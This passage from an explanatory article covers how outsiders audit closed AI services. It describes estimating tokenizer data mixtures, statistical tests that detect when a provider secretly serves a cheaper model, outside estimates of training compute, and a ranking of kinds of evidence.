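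Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, collected inequalities like this from thousands of joins and calculated the mixture that fitted them best. They tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. For mixtures of ten languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points. The error grew to about 1.7 points when they built the tokenizer from general web text but used samples from Wikipedia. An outsider studying a commercial tokenizer never has samples from exactly the right source.

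An estimated 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with about 3% for GPT-3.5's. Code made up about 63% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and about 58% for the one used by the first two generations of Claude. Anthropic didn't publish Claude 3's tokenizer, so the same estimates weren't possible for that model.

All these figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its original LLaMA, but the method gave 23.1%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a separate collection with many more books. For Llama 3, Meta copied the first 100,000 joins from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so analysing those joins would reveal information about OpenAI's data, not Meta's.

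### Which model is answering

Sometimes a customer only wants to know whether a service is running the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that charges for a model with 70 billion parameters but answers with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. A good audit should detect this substitution without accusing honest providers, even if the provider tries to evade it.

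Since a hidden prompt can change the name a model gives, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared text instead. They sent the same prompts to a service and to a copy of the advertised model, collected several answers from each, and counted how often two answers had the same character in the same position. The difference between the two sources is:

difference = average match within A + average match within B − 2 × average match between A and B

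If A always answered "cat" and B always answered "car", two answers from A would match in 3 characters, as would two from B, but an answer from A would match one from B in only 2. The difference would be 3 + 3 − (2 × 2) = 2. If both always answered "cat", it would be 0. Real answers vary, so the researchers also calculated how large a difference chance alone would produce.

With about ten answers for each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected changes such as added watermarks or reduced numerical precision 77.4% of the time. It detected a mild reduction in precision, to 16-bit numbers, much less often. It nearly always detected a complete change of model, but when it compared characters instead of tokens, it distinguished the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only about 75% of the time.

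In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models failed the test. Text from one of Perplexity's services differed from the text of Meta's original model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Compression, fine-tuning or a mistake in the sampling code could also change the text, so failing the test doesn't show that a service had swapped the model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this problem and a subtler form of substitution, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest differences in sampling settings or default system prompts tend to shift all of a service's answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that look odd for the advertised model under any reasonable settings. In the paper's evaluation, which covered 26 honest services and almost 144,000 responses, other tests adjusted to tolerate the same differences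 couldn't detect a provider that replaced 10% of 200 answers.

Outsiders have no copy of a closed model's weights to compare against, but they can use the official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. The outputs of one service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed significantly from OpenAI's on two sets of questions. A service that passes this comparison could still use another model for other prompts, so the audit doesn't treat a pass as proof of honesty.

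Comparing a service's current outputs with its earlier ones can show when something changed. If token scores are available, the rank argument can be used to narrow down what changed. Finlayson and colleagues explain that if the scores change but remain combinations of the same basic columns, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Retraining the whole model would normally change the columns too.

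### Estimates of training compute

Outsiders also estimate how much computing a company used to train a model. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish says they generally overestimate it, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Another IT之家 article, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, revealed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far less.

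One likely cause is that people infer compute from ability. McCandlish credits much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, which an outsider can easily mistake for a bigger training run. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models shows how ability can mislead people about compute. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 after pretraining, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902 (lower is better). But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capability Index, 149 to 137, because reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining loss.

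Kaplan's limit is less useful for checking Li's sizes than it might seem. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters, as Li estimates, and that Anthropic trained it on 10 trillion tokens. If every parameter were active for every token, training would take about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the limit. If only a tenth were active, it would take about 2.1 × 10²⁵, well under the limit. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so Fable 5 might also be an exception.

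Anthropic gave no exact figures for individual models, so outsiders can't calculate how far off their estimates were. The disclosure doesn't look like an attempt to avoid regulation. The company has a stake in the subject because some AI laws apply only above a compute threshold, but it has recommended lowering that threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would bring more of its own models under the rules.

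### Ranking the evidence

When several kinds of evidence bear on the same claim about a closed system, this is a reasonable order in which to trust them:

| Place | Evidence | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code, weights or configuration files that the developer has published or confirmed, including confirmed leaks | Anyone can inspect the thing itself, though the company may be running a different version. |
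| 2 | Measurements that follow from the system's structure, such as the rank of its scores | They don't depend on the company's candour, and OpenAI confirmed five of them exactly. Each covers only one property. |
| 3 | The developer's documentation and specific public statements | The developer knows the answer but chooses what to reveal and how precisely. |
| 4 | Prompts and files that the chatbot could read, with a tool log or an official copy to check them against | The chatbot had a real source, and the user can test for invention. They cover only what the company gave the model. |
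| 5 | Statistical estimates of size, cutoff, training data or the model being served | They respond to the real system, but their errors can be large and their assumptions hard to check. |
| 6 | Reconstructions that match the system's behaviour | They show that a design is possible, but other designs could behave the same way. |
| 7 | Unaided self-description, including generated code | The model usually had no access to the facts and would probably have written much the same about a different system. |

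The order isn't fixed. A file that leaked a year ago may describe code the company has since replaced, so a current measurement would be the better guide. Within fifth place, the cutoff quizzes should rank above the size estimates, since an error of a few months usually matters less than not knowing whether a model has 1.5 trillion or 15 trillion parameters.
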